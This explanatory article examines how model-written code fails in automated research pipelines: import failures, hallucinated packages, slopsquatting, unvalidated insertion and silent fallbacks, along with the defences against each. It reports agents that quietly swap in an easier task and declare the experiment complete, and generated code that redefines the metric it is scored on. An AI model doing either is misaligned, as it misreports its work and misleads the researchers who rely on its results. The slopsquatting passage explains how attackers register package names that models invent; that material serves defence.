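# Reliability of model-written code in automated research pipelines: import failures, unvalidated insertion and silent fallback

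## What happens to code after a model writes it in a research pipeline?

An automated research pipeline is software that takes an experiment from idea to reported result, with a language model doing some or all of the steps. The model may propose a hypothesis, write the experiment as a program, interpret the numbers and draft the paper. The harness, the fixed code around the model, runs, times, scores and records what the model writes. People read little of the generated program and sometimes none of it, so the meaning of the reported result depends heavily on how the harness treats that program.

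Generated code may fail to import, meaning that the programming language cannot load it because a package, module, name or version is missing or wrong. The pipeline may insert the code into a larger program without checking that it fits. The intended component may also fail and a simpler one run in its place, while the finished paper still names the component that failed. These failures are accidents or habits that models picked up in training. Deliberate sabotage is a separate subject.

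### A working pipeline: AutoResearchClaw

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source pipeline that divides research into 23 stages, including scoping a topic, searching the literature, designing and running an experiment, drafting a paper and checking its citations. Stage 10 writes the code, stage 12 runs it without calling a language model, and stage 13 repairs or improves it. In stage 14, several model instances with assigned roles, including a sceptic, debate the results. Stage 17 drafts the paper. Nobody intervenes in the fully automatic mode. A run costs roughly $3 to $15 in model usage.

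The experiment runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed packages. AutoResearchClaw's container starts with more than 80 scientific Python packages and 8 GB of memory, and by default it allows an experiment five to ten minutes. It has network access while it installs further packages and fetches data, but not while the experiment runs, so that the code cannot download ready-made results or send anything out. A program that needs another package at that point cannot download it.

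When an experiment fails, a repair loop reads the error, obtains a targeted fix from the model and runs the code again, until the experiment works or the repair budget runs out. The pipeline can also refine a weak experiment up to ten times and switch to another hypothesis up to twice. Liu and colleagues tested the repair loop by switching it off on ten topics, with three attempts at each. The number of topics that ended in a finished manuscript fell from ten to six. The effect is large, but it is measured in finished manuscripts, so a repair that got the code running by dropping the difficult part would count as much as any other.

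### From request to result

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline on several topics, including tuning a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees. The experiment compares three ways of finding good settings: grid search, which tries every combination on a list; random search, which samples combinations at random; and Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to pick the next combination. Suppose the language model has put the Bayesian optimiser in its own file.

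The request for an experiment commonly sits in a configuration file, a short text file whose lines name the choices for a run. In an example from *Hydra Composition*, a documentation page for the experiment-management tool DVC, three lines select the dataset, the model and the optimizer for a machine-learning experiment. The model line reads "resnet", and changing that word selects one of two other models, each with its own settings file. Similarly, in the database example in Hydra's *Grouping config files*, adding the name "postgresql" to the command that starts the program adds that database's settings to the configuration. The program only prints its configuration, so it would print the same lines on a machine with no PostgreSQL database.

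The requested configuration is the method, data, model and settings that the experiment was meant to use, and the effective configuration is the ones that the run actually used. A configuration file records the requested configuration.

AutoResearchClaw then gives the model about 1,700 lines of instructions for writing the code. Some apply directly to the optimiser and require code labelled "Bayesian Optimisation" to contain a statistical model of the results, a rule for choosing the next point, and updates as results arrive. Presumably, models had been using the label for code that lacked one or more of these.

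The next step is validation, which here means any test that generated code must pass before the pipeline uses its output. AutoResearchClaw first examines the code without running it. It checks that the Python syntax is valid, searches for forbidden operations such as shell commands, and compares the imported modules with a list of permitted ones. It also looks for signs of an empty experiment, such as supposedly different variants with identical code, or results typed in as constants. Some violations block the code, while others are only logged. Because these checks do not load the file, they do not detect when a permitted package is missing from the container.

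A Python program loads code from another file or an installed package by importing it, and Python's *The import system* sets out the steps. Python looks first in a cache of modules already loaded, then among the modules built into the language, then through a list of locations that are mostly folders on disk. If it finds the module, it runs the module's code, which creates its functions and classes, and assigns the module to a name that the importing program can use. If it finds nothing, it raises a ModuleNotFoundError. Because importing a file runs it, one faulty line outside any function can stop the import, and so can a missing package that the file itself imports.

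An imported optimiser runs only when other code calls it. Insertion means placing generated code inside a larger program that makes this call. (Some papers call this "injection", without meaning an attack.) Here the larger program is the script that applies all three search methods to the same data. The script must call the right function with the right arguments and get back a value in the expected form. AutoResearchClaw also inserts its own read-only module into the generated program. Measurements can leave the experiment only through that module, so the generated code cannot redefine how the pipeline measures it.

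When a script tries something Python cannot do, such as dividing by zero or importing a missing module, Python raises an exception. The exception interrupts the work and passes from the function where it arose to the function that called it, and so on, until it reaches code that handles it. If no code handles it, the program stops and prints a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the error.

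Python code handles exceptions with a try statement. As Python's *Errors and Exceptions* explains, Python first runs the lines under "try" and skips those under "except" if no exception occurs. If one does occur, Python skips the remaining "try" lines. If the exception matches the type named in the "except" clause, Python runs the lines under "except" and then continues after the whole statement. A handler also catches exceptions from any function that the "try" lines call, directly or indirectly. One try statement around the call to the optimiser therefore covers every line of the optimiser and of the packages it uses.

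An exception handler catches only errors of the type it names. That type can be narrow, such as the one for missing files, or it can be the general type Exception, which matches nearly every error. The official tutorial recommends being as specific as possible and letting unexpected exceptions pass through. Programmers who catch Exception most often print or log the error and then raise it again so that the caller can handle it too.

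When a program ends, it returns a whole number to the operating system, called its exit code or exit status. GNU's *Exit status*, part of the manual for a standard set of Unix commands, documents the convention that zero means success for the vast majority of commands and any other value means failure. A Python program that stops on an unhandled exception automatically ends with code 1, as mathspp's *Setting the exit code* demonstrates. The exit code is convenient because a harness can act on it without any information about the experiment. But a program that catches its exception and continues to its last line normally ends with 0, the same code as a program in which nothing went wrong.

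Scoring turns the output into the number that decides what happens next, in this case the forest's cross-validation score under each search method. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of such systems, that this step can catch little compared with its counterpart in ordinary programming. On the usual benchmarks, a coding agent's bug fix is run against hidden tests that people wrote beforehand, and a plausible but wrong fix should fail them. A research experiment has no such test, and if the experiment is new, nobody knows the right number in advance.

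The pipeline writes the report last. AutoResearchClaw collects the experiment's numbers in a registry, builds the paper's tables from it, and rejects a draft if its results section contains a number that isn't in the registry. When Liu and colleagues removed this check, five of ten papers reached the acceptance score, and three of those five contained values that no run had measured. The check therefore helps catch invented numbers, but it can do little about wrong labels. If the program records a random-search score under the heading "Bayesian optimisation", the number in the paper still matches the one in the registry.

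### Crash, wrong answer and silent fallback

If a fault in the optimiser raises an exception that nothing catches, the script stops with a nonzero exit code and a traceback that points to a line. There is no score to misread, and a repair loop has an error to work on. But a failure can still surface late. Of 70 AutoResearchClaw runs with varying amounts of human guidance, 13 produced no valid paper, and 11 of those 13 stopped only at stage 17, where the pipeline does not draft a paper without usable measurements. Missing packages were among the recurring causes, and they surfaced several stages after the code that needed them.

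Code can run to the end and still compute the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues list cases that a grader finds by reading the code instead of trusting its labels. In one, NOTEARS, a method for discovering causal structure, is implemented as plain Lasso, an ordinary penalised regression. Some errors are also visible in the results. On a topic that compared eight strategies for cross-validation (estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding out part of the data), the fully automatic run reported zero bias and zero variance for all eight. A checker inside the pipeline flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The manuscript then passed the check on numbers because the zeros were real measurements.

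A fallback is a substitute that runs when the intended component fails. It is silent if it leaves no sign in the result, the exit status or the report. For the optimiser, this could mean that random search runs but is labelled Bayesian optimisation. There is no traceback, the exit code is 0, and the score is believable because random search is a sensible way to tune a forest. Reading the code does not show which method ran either, because the file contains the Bayesian optimiser, perhaps without any mistakes, and the method used depends on which branch Python took during that run.

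A subtle bug can also produce a believable result, but it stays in the code, where a careful reader or a later test may find it. A fallback may run on some machines and not others. Someone who reruns the experiment on a computer that has the missing package will run the intended method and probably get a somewhat different score, with no indication of why.

An outsider needs a trace of the original run to tell whether the fallback ran, because the source code looks the same either way. Ding and colleagues examined the public record of 24 runnable research systems and found that 20 released their code, but only 9 released random seeds or execution traces, and a seed alone would not show which branch ran. One person did most of the classification, and nobody tested whether the released repositories work. A second person agreed about the released artefacts in nine of ten sampled cases, so the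 gap between code and seeds or traces is probably real.

### Where a fallback can sit

A fallback can be in the generated code itself. The model writes a try statement, or an equivalent test, that switches to a simpler method during the experiment if the main one doesn't work.

The harness can also contain a fallback, written by the people who built the pipeline. AutoResearchClaw has one for code generation. It rates the complexity of each experiment plan from 0 to 1 and sends plans above 0.6 to an external coding agent. If that agent fails, a built-in agent plans the program and writes it file by file. If the built-in agent also fails, an older generator writes the program in a single attempt. The code for a complex plan may therefore come from the simplest of the three generators, even if the experiment itself contains no fallback. The substitution is silent unless the pipeline records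 which generator wrote the program.

A fallback can also occur when an agent, meaning a model that chooses its own next action, rewrites the task. If the task does not work as set, the agent may replace it with an easier one that uses less data or a simpler method. Ding and colleagues describe agents that produce some number, on some subset, under some configuration, and declare the experiment complete. This can happen in any round of a repair loop. The final run may raise no exception, and the program may contain no alternative branch, because the agent has already rewritten the program to do the easier task from the start. The run then matches the code but not the original request. Ding and colleagues conclude that exposing this mismatch requires a target fixed in advance and held outside the agent.

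## Why does generated code fail to import?

Suppose the file containing the Bayesian optimiser imports a statistics package. The import fails if the package does not exist, if the container lacks a version with the functions the file imports, or if the file uses the package's install name when its import name is different. Imports can also fail in other generated files if they use the wrong name for the optimiser. Python raises a ModuleNotFoundError if it cannot find a module, and the more general ImportError if it finds the module but not the requested name inside it. Either error can stop the run, or the code may catch it and fall back to a simpler method.

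In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 complete projects, then ran each one in a clean environment with only the packages the agent had listed. Of the 300, 205 ran as delivered, including 107 of the 120 Python projects. Missing packages accounted for 10.5% of the failures, and most of the rest came from faults in the code itself, such as bad syntax or wrong file paths. Newer agents would probably do better than these, which date from 2025, but results would probably be worse with prompts that didn't require a complete list of dependencies.

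### Invented packages

Python programmers mostly install packages from PyPI, a public registry, with a tool called pip. The JavaScript equivalent is npm. A package hallucination occurs when a model names a package that does not exist. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of "pip install pdfgenius", a command a model could recommend. If nobody has registered that name, the installation fails, and so does any import that depends on it.

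The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions.

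| Model | All package mentions | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Python answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 4.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 5.11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 5.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.68% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 3.85% |

The Python columns matter most for research pipelines. GPT-5.4-mini looks good in the last of these partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of all prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, is no longer an outlier. The best newer model is about level with the best 2024 model, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%), so most of the improvement since 2024 has been among open models. That improvement may not extend to small open models, which Churilov did not test.

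All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 of them for Python. More than half of these differ by a single character from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or applied the same naming conventions too broadly. If so, asking a second model to confirm a package name is a weak check.

How often models invent package names depends heavily on the request. Prompts written by a language model produced more invented names (about 5% of mentions) than questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow (2% to 3%). Since a pipeline's coding requests are often model-written too, the higher figure may be the better guide. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found no invented packages in 1,134 answers from six models to ordinary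 Python tasks. When they wrote 100 prompts naming obscure or made-up libraries, 244 of the 600 answers imported something that did not exist. Research code probably falls between these extremes, because it uses both popular numerical packages and specialised ones that few people have written about.

### Real packages under another name

Some Python packages are installed under one name and imported under another. OpenCV is installed with pip as "opencv-python" but imported as "cv2", Pillow is imported as "PIL", and PyYAML is imported as "yaml". A model can write the correct import line and still cause a failure if the harness tries to install a package called "cv2". The model can also get the package name wrong. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends installing "google-protobuf". Python programs import "google.protobuf", but the package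 is called "protobuf".

This mismatch between import names and package names also caused errors in measuring hallucination. The first three versions of Churilov's paper counted some correct imports as invented packages because the package had a different name. They also compared the models' answers with package lists from 2025, so a package registered between the lists and the experiment counted as invented. Version 4, from November 2026, checks every name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also compares each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so a package registered after the answer still counts as invented.

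The models' rates ranged from 4.62% to 6.10% before the correction, which lowered each of them by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were correct import names, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The list of shared names shrank from a reported 127 to 104.

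The corrected rates still contain some error, but they are much better estimates than the ones they replace. The table that links import names to packages covers about 1,157 common cases, so the study still counts rarer mismatches as inventions. On the other hand, the study misses packages that a model lists in a requirements file, and the prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them.

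### Outdated versions and interfaces

A coding agent can choose the right package but install the wrong version. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take machine-learning ideas to finished papers with little human help. One experiment needed a software version of Hanabi, a card game researchers use to study cooperation. The agent had instructions to search for the most recent version, but it skipped the search and installed version 0.5.2 of DeepMind's hanabi-learning-env. It also kept using an outdated command for making local files available on Modal, a cloud computing service, despite contrary instructions and updated documentation.

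Trehan and Chopra responded by leaving library details out of early planning and supplying the documentation when the agent wrote the code. The agent still often attributed errors to the library imports and reverted to the versions from its training data. A repair loop can therefore reintroduce a version problem that was already fixed. These observations come from four projects with 2025 models, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

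Code that uses an outdated interface can import without error and fail later. In one failed program in *ML²B*, a benchmark by Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025), the model passed the setting "early_stopping_rounds" to the training function of LightGBM, a package for decision-tree models. LightGBM removed that setting in version 4.0.0, so the import succeeds but the program fails when it starts training. If the call to the training function is inside a broad try statement, the handler treats this error the same way as a missing package.

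Generated code can also fail to import because it uses names newer than the installed package version. In *UI2App*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had six models build web applications with a fixed set of packages, and 101 builds still failed after up to three rounds of repair. In 35 of them, the code imported an icon that the installed icon package did not contain. GPT-5.4, for example, imported "Funnel", the newer name for an icon called "Filter" in the installed version. These are JavaScript applications, so the proportions may not carry over to research code, but the same failure occurs in Python when a model uses a function's new name and the container has an older release.

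### Mismatched names between generated files

A model that writes a program in several files has to keep its own names consistent. If one file defines "BayesOptimizer" and another tries to import "BayesianOptimizer" from it, the import fails because the file has no class by that name. Six of the 101 failures in Chen and colleagues' study were such mismatches, and another five came from wrong paths between files. In one case, a page used a component called CollectionCard without importing it. The build succeeded, and the error appeared only when the home page first loaded.

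Importing the right names is harder in long sessions. Trehan and Chopra's agent incorrectly recalled functions that it had defined near the start of a project. AutoResearchClaw tries to prevent this by generating each file after the ones it imports. Liu and colleagues give the model a summary of the earlier files, extracted from the files' syntax, so it can look up names instead of recalling them.

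A file may also fail to load because of code that runs during the import. Trofimova and colleagues' grader imports particular functions from each submission and runs them itself. Python programmers usually put the lines that start a program under a condition that is true only when someone runs the file directly. Some models left this condition out, so the grader could not import the functions it needed, which might themselves have been fine.

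### Software missing from the sandbox

Sometimes the code is correct but the container lacks a package it needs. An agent writing a web scraper might list two packages and omit a third, beautifulsoup4, which the code uses to parse the pages. An agent can also list the wrong package. In Chen and colleagues' study, a model declared "react-calendar" and then imported "react-big-calendar".

AutoResearchClaw can install more packages before the experiment starts, but only those that its installer can fetch and build. Scientific software is often harder to install. Programs that simulate particle collisions, for instance, are often written in C++ or Fortran, and researchers may have to compile them for their own machine. If such a program is not already in the container, a repair loop may be unable to add it in the time allowed.

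This matters for ARC-Bench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to compare research pipelines. Besides 25 machine-learning topics, it has 10 in high-energy physics, 7 in systems biology and 3 in statistics. According to Liu and colleagues, most existing systems cannot produce a paper at all on the scientific topics when given the same inputs, so the benchmark scores the code, its execution, the results and their reproducibility on these topics. Missing software is a plausible part of the reason these systems fail, but a system can also fail because the model does not know enough physics or biology to set up a simulation, and installing the right simulator would not fix that.

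### Slopsquatting

Importing a package that a model invented fails only until someone registers the name. In an attack called slopsquatting, the attacker asks popular models for code, collects the nonexistent packages they recommend, and uploads hostile code under those names. When a model later recommends one of them to someone else, the installation and the import both succeed, and the hostile code runs. Registration is free, and Churilov's survey of five models cost about $1,160 in model usage. An attacker who registered a name that all five models invent could reach users of all five.

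An automated pipeline is easy to attack because nobody reads the package name before installation. AutoResearchClaw cuts off the network during the experiment, which limits what hostile code can send out. But pip can run code from a package while installing it, when the network is still on.

Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later. One of the 25 contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of them. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. An invented name can lead to an attack, but it is far more likely to cause a failed installation.

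Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names in April, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts registrations. One of the 104 published names was registered, about the same rate as among unpublished names. The groups were small, though, so the main comparison could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

### What the different checks catch

The simplest defence is an existence check, which looks up the package name in the registry. A "not found" reply is strong evidence that the installation will fail. A positive reply shows only that somebody registered the name. The package could still be unsafe, differ from the one the model meant, or lack the function the code needs.

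Hillah and colleagues give the example of two packages, pyzenith and chartcraft. They prompted models for code using these names, and several models wrote it. Both names turned out to be on PyPI, registered only months earlier and with no author listed. The packages pass an existence check, but a check of their age and author details flags them for review, with an estimated 30% probability of a problem. Neither package is known to be malicious, and both may be ordinary new projects.

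Raj and Sahu report that half of the 179 package mentions their detector flagged used names already registered on PyPI, and they describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes. This overstates the threat, because 54 of the 90 flags in this half fell on "pil", "faiss", "tabula", "haystack", "camelot" and "skimage", which are the normal import names of well-known packages. Many of the flagged lines may have been correct imports. A harness that installs packages by their import names can still install the wrong one, because "pip install skimage" fetches whatever somebody registered as "skimage", not the image-processing package scikit-image.

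Name reconciliation addresses this with a table that links import names to package names. Raj and Sahu use a table of 24 entries and, for security, consult it only after the registry returns "not found". If an attacker registered a package called "cv2" and the detector consulted the table first, it would look up opencv-python, approve it, and let the installer fetch the attacker's "cv2". When the detector checks the registry first, it examines the "cv2" package itself, but it also raises false alarms on names like "skimage". Churilov treats names in import lines differently from names in install commands, and a pipeline could do the same. It would translate an import line into the package that provides it and install that package, but check an install command exactly as written.

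A lock file records the exact version of every package in an installation, including those that other packages require, usually with a digital fingerprint of each file. Vangala and colleagues' projects declared about 3 packages on average but used 37 when they ran. The installer fetches most of the undeclared packages automatically, but their versions can change between runs unless a lock file fixes them. A lock file also preserves a bad choice of package. Security scanners can compare the file with a database of known malware, but this helps only after somebody has reported the package. Neither pyzenith nor chartcraft was in that database when Hillah and colleagues checked.

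An allow-list permits only packages approved in advance. It blocks a newly registered malicious package even if nobody has reported it yet. It also blocks legitimate packages that nobody thought to include, and a new experiment is quite likely to need one. Approved packages must still be installed in the container before code can import them.

Decoding-time constraints act earlier, while the model is writing. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a set of candidates. PackMonitor, built by Liu, Liu and colleagues, detects when the model is writing an install command. Once the model starts on the package name, the tool removes every candidate token that could not lead to a name on a given list. It permits a space or a new line only when the name is complete. This reduced the rate of invented packages to zero on all five models tested, including one that had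 started at 11.6%, and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer. Asking CodeLlama, an older open model, to check and correct its own answers lowered its rate only from 26.28% to 25.51%.

PackMonitor's guarantee covers only install commands, so a program can still import a module that doesn't exist. The tool also needs access to the model's token probabilities during generation, which hosted models often do not provide. The guarantee further depends on the list of allowed packages. If the list is all of PyPI, the model can still choose a hostile package that is already registered. A curated list keeps that package out but has the same gaps as any other allow-list. With either list, the model may choose a real package that does something other than what the program needs.

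These checks cover packages but not the functions inside them. A pipeline can test whether the imported names exist by importing the generated file in the same container that will run the experiment. This would catch a missing package, a renamed class or a mismatch between two files within seconds. It would not catch the removed LightGBM setting, because Python doesn't check a function's arguments until the program calls the function.

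## What can go wrong when generated code is inserted without validation?

A generated file that imports successfully can still fail when the larger program calls it or uses its output. Without validation, a mistake in the file may stop the experiment hours later, or change its result without raising an error. The likely mistakes depend partly on how the pipeline inserts the code.

### Four ways to insert code

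A pipeline can add generated code as a new module, such as a file that holds a Bayesian optimiser. Keeping the code separate makes its faults easier to find. But a script that imports the optimiser and never calls it will still run without an error.

The pipeline can also replace one function in a program that already works. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* with FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. People write a skeleton of the program, and the model rewrites only the function that makes the key decisions. The skeleton calls that function by name, so the new version will run, but it must accept the same arguments and return the same kind of value as the old one.

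A third option is to pass the code as a string to Python's exec function, which runs it inside the current program. Python checks the syntax of the whole string first, but it finds most other errors only when it reaches the faulty line. By then the earlier lines have run and may have changed variables that the rest of the program uses.

Finally, the pipeline can patch an existing script. In AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, the model writes pairs of passages, one to find in the current program and one to put in its place. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the example of an image-classification training script in which the model enlarges a neural network from three blocks to six. One function creates the blocks and another passes the data through them, so the patch has to change both. Changing only the first would create three blocks that never receive data.

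A patch can also fail to apply. Python's ordinary text replacement returns the text unchanged when it finds no match. A harness that relied on it would run the old script again and record the result as the new script's score.

### Faults that survive the import

Suppose the main script calls a generated optimiser function with two arguments, the number of trials (50) and then a random seed (7). If the function accepts only one argument, Python raises an error at the call. If it accepts both but in the opposite order, Python raises no error and the optimiser runs 7 trials with seed 50, which is a much weaker search than intended.

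Mismatched array shapes can cause similar trouble. NumPy, Python's standard array package, stretches arrays of different shapes to fit each other where its rules allow. Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 3 in a flat array, and a model predicts them perfectly but returns its predictions as a column. Subtracting the predictions from the true values then gives a three-by-three table of the differences between every true value and every prediction. The mean squared error comes out as 1.33 instead of 0.

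Inserted code can also change the state of the program around it. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model's code subtracts the 50 but returns text. If Python runs the code from a string and checks the result's type only afterwards, the balance is already 50, and a retry would subtract another 50. In an experiment, the shared state is often the random number generator. An optimiser that resets the global seed to the same value each time it runs could make a later random search draw the same combinations in every repetition, and the spread between repetitions would look too small.

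An unused component is a piece of inserted code that loads without error but is never called or has no effect on the result. The script may call an older function instead, or call the new one and discard its output. The code may also define settings that it never uses, which AutoResearchClaw's instructions to the model forbid.

Generated code can run and still change nothing, because it does the same thing as the code it replaced. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* describes AutoModSAT, which has a model rewrite functions inside a program that solves logical formulas. The model sometimes produced code that looked different from the original but behaved identically, so AutoModSAT has another model screen out such code before testing. A missed duplicate wastes only one test in that search, but in a research paper it could lead to a claim that a component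 helps when any measured difference is noise. AutoResearchClaw's check for identical code probably misses variants that are written differently but compute the same thing.

### Sandboxes and protected scoring code

Generated code can also redefine the metric. A script might measure the forest's accuracy on its training data and report it as cross-validation accuracy, which would make nearly any forest look excellent.

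AutoResearchClaw makes both its stored datasets and the module that reports measurements read-only. The experiment runs without administrator rights in a container that the pipeline deletes afterwards. Liu and colleagues also ban exec and similar functions from generated code. These measures keep a faulty experiment from damaging the data or affecting the next experiment.

These measures protect the score less well. The generated code still computes the number it passes to the reporting function, which accepts accuracy on the training data like any other value. Making a file read-only protects only the copy on disk, because Python code can normally assign a different function to the same name in memory. It is safer to have the experiment save its predictions and let a separate program compute the score, using correct answers that the experiment cannot read. This works for prediction tasks,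 but many experiments measure something else, such as running time or the behaviour of a simulation.

### Code that compiled without its model

Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, built a pipeline that prepares machine-learning models for microcontrollers, which are very small single-chip computers. In the last step, a language model writes the program that runs on the device. In their test task, this program had to read a colour sensor and use a trained model to classify what the sensor detected. One generated program included the expected libraries and compiled without error, but it only ran a colour-sensor routine and had no code to prepare the trained model's input or use the model.

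Morabito and Wu counted a program as successful only if it compiled, ran and did the task on the device. By that standard, GPT-4o succeeded in 15% to 30% of attempts, depending on how they formatted the same instructions. Most failures were ordinary, such as syntax errors, so the program without a model may be a rare case. Current models would probably succeed more often, but successful compilation still doesn't show that a program does the intended task.

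The pipeline had a similar problem earlier, while preparing the data. Some scripts printed a success message and gave the location of a file they had never written. The pipeline treated the step as successful, and the next step failed when it tried to load the file. Checking that the file exists would have caught this immediately. Morabito and Wu suggest checking whether the device program calls the function that runs the model. That check would have caught this program, but it would miss one that calls the model and doesn't use its output.

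### A validated pipeline that uses unapproved code

A pipeline can test code thoroughly and then use it regardless of the results. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) describes ARA, which writes programs that estimate cause and effect from existing data such as medical records. ARA first creates an artificial dataset with a known effect, and up to three more that violate the assumptions of the analysis. The models that write the analysis cannot see the correct answers.

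Each script must pass a syntax check, a short test run and a review by another model, which compares it with the study plan. It must then recover the known effect and detect the planted violations. When a script fails, a model repairs it and the checks start again. The loop ends when a script passes every check or after 12 iterations. If none has passed by then, ARA still forwards the last script it produced.

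Girshovitz and colleagues state this openly, and ARA keeps a full record of the checks. But their results combine approved and unapproved scripts, so they can't be used to measure how much more reliable the approved ones are. ARA gave no confidence interval for 11 of 33 precisely worded questions and 13 of 33 vague ones, while a single unchecked script from Claude Opus 4.6 gave none for 7 of the precise questions and 5 of the vague ones. Some of ARA's omissions were justified, because it had warned that the data could not support a causal estimate. ARA cost about $12 to $13 per question, compared with about $0.15 for the single script, so it should at least tell users whether the script behind a result passed. It could withhold unapproved scripts, or mark every result that comes from one.

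### Score or discard

FunSearch runs every new program on a set of test inputs and discards those that exceed its time or memory limit or produce invalid output. It scores the remaining programs and stores them in a database, from which it picks good examples to include in the next prompt. FunSearch can discard many programs because it uses a fast model to generate about a million of them for a problem.

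The skeleton makes this approach safer. One of FunSearch's problems is to find large cap sets, which are sets of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The generated function gives each point a priority, and the skeleton adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would put three in a line. A useless function therefore still produces a valid set, only a smaller one. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

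If the priority function had caught an error of its own and given every point the same priority, the score would still have been correct, because it is the size of a set that anyone can check. A fallback does little harm when the result is itself a checkable object. Most research papers instead make a claim about the method that produced a number, and readers can't tell from the number which method ran.

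Eureka uses a similar loop to write reward functions, which score how well a simulated robot is doing during training. According to *Materials science in the era of large language models*, Eureka tests the functions in simulation and puts the best ones, with their performance statistics, into the next prompt. A function that crashes has no performance results, so it can't be selected. The simulation also tracks quantities such as how long the robot stays upright. These measurements matter because the generated code defines the reward, so a high reward alone is little evidence that the robot is doing well.

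AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and a full evaluation can take 100 hours of computing. AlphaEvolve therefore tests each program on a small scale first to filter out faulty ones. Users can add progressively harder tests, and a program reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the database.

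All three systems need a score that a computer can calculate, and Novikov and colleagues accept that this rules out tasks with manual experiments. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* adds that users must supply a program that already works. The approach is also a poor fit for experiments that compare methods, because a pipeline could keep discarding versions of the Bayesian optimiser until one beat random search. It would then have selected the result it was supposed to test.

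### Type checks before the code runs

In some programming languages, a compiler checks that every name exists and every value has the declared type before the program runs. LACUNA applies this check to code that a model writes while the program is running. The programmer marks where the program needs a value, states its type and describes the task. The model writes the code in Scala, and the compiler checks it as if a person had typed it there.

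If the code fails the check, none of it runs, and the model receives the error messages and tries again. In the balance example, the compiler rejects the code because it returns text instead of a whole number, and the balance stays at 100. If the model uses up its retries, LACUNA raises an exception. The surrounding program can catch that exception and run something else, so even a strict check can end in a fallback.

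The share of code this check rejects varies widely by model and task. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for difficult search questions and 22.4% of its code for retail customer service. It rejected 3.2% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's code in retail and 89% in telecom. Of the 392 customer-service tasks, LACUNA solved 76.0% with DeepSeek, while an ordinary agent that calls tools directly solved 90.0%. With Gemini the gap was smaller, 29.1% against 33.2%. Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's results on these tasks as on par with the ordinary agent's, but their DeepSeek figures don't support this.

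A type check also does little to show that the code is correct. An optimiser that returns a valid combination of settings has the correct type even if it chose them at random. Ordinary types usually do not record the shape of an array either, so the faulty subtraction described earlier could pass. Zhao and colleagues suggest, as future work, types that include such properties. For most research pipelines, the larger obstacle is that they use Python, which does not enforce types before running code.

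### Checks where the parts meet

*iML* (Le, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps Python and checks the data as it passes between parts of the program. The system builds machine-learning programs for prediction competitions. One agent writes the code that prepares the data and another writes the code that trains the model. During planning, a third agent writes a contract that specifies the types, array shapes and columns that the data-preparation code must deliver and the training code must accept.

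iML runs the preparation code on the real data and compares the output with the contract. It then joins the two parts and tries out the whole program before full training. If something fails, iML uses the error message and the contract to locate the fault, and repairs only the part responsible where possible.

Le and colleagues tested these choices on 20 competitions by removing them one at a time. Without the checks that run the code, valid submissions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average score fell from 0.82 to 0.67. Writing everything as one script had almost the same effect, with 80% valid submissions and a score of 0.69. The average counts a failed run as zero. Among valid submissions alone, it works out to about 0.91 with the checks and 0.84 without them, so the checks seem to improve even programs that would run anyway. The drop in valid submissions amounts to only two competitions,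 so the fall from 80% to 45% in the share of submissions that beat the median human entry is stronger evidence.

Repair rounds also increased the share of valid submissions, from 40% with none to 60% with one. The gains levelled off after about ten rounds.

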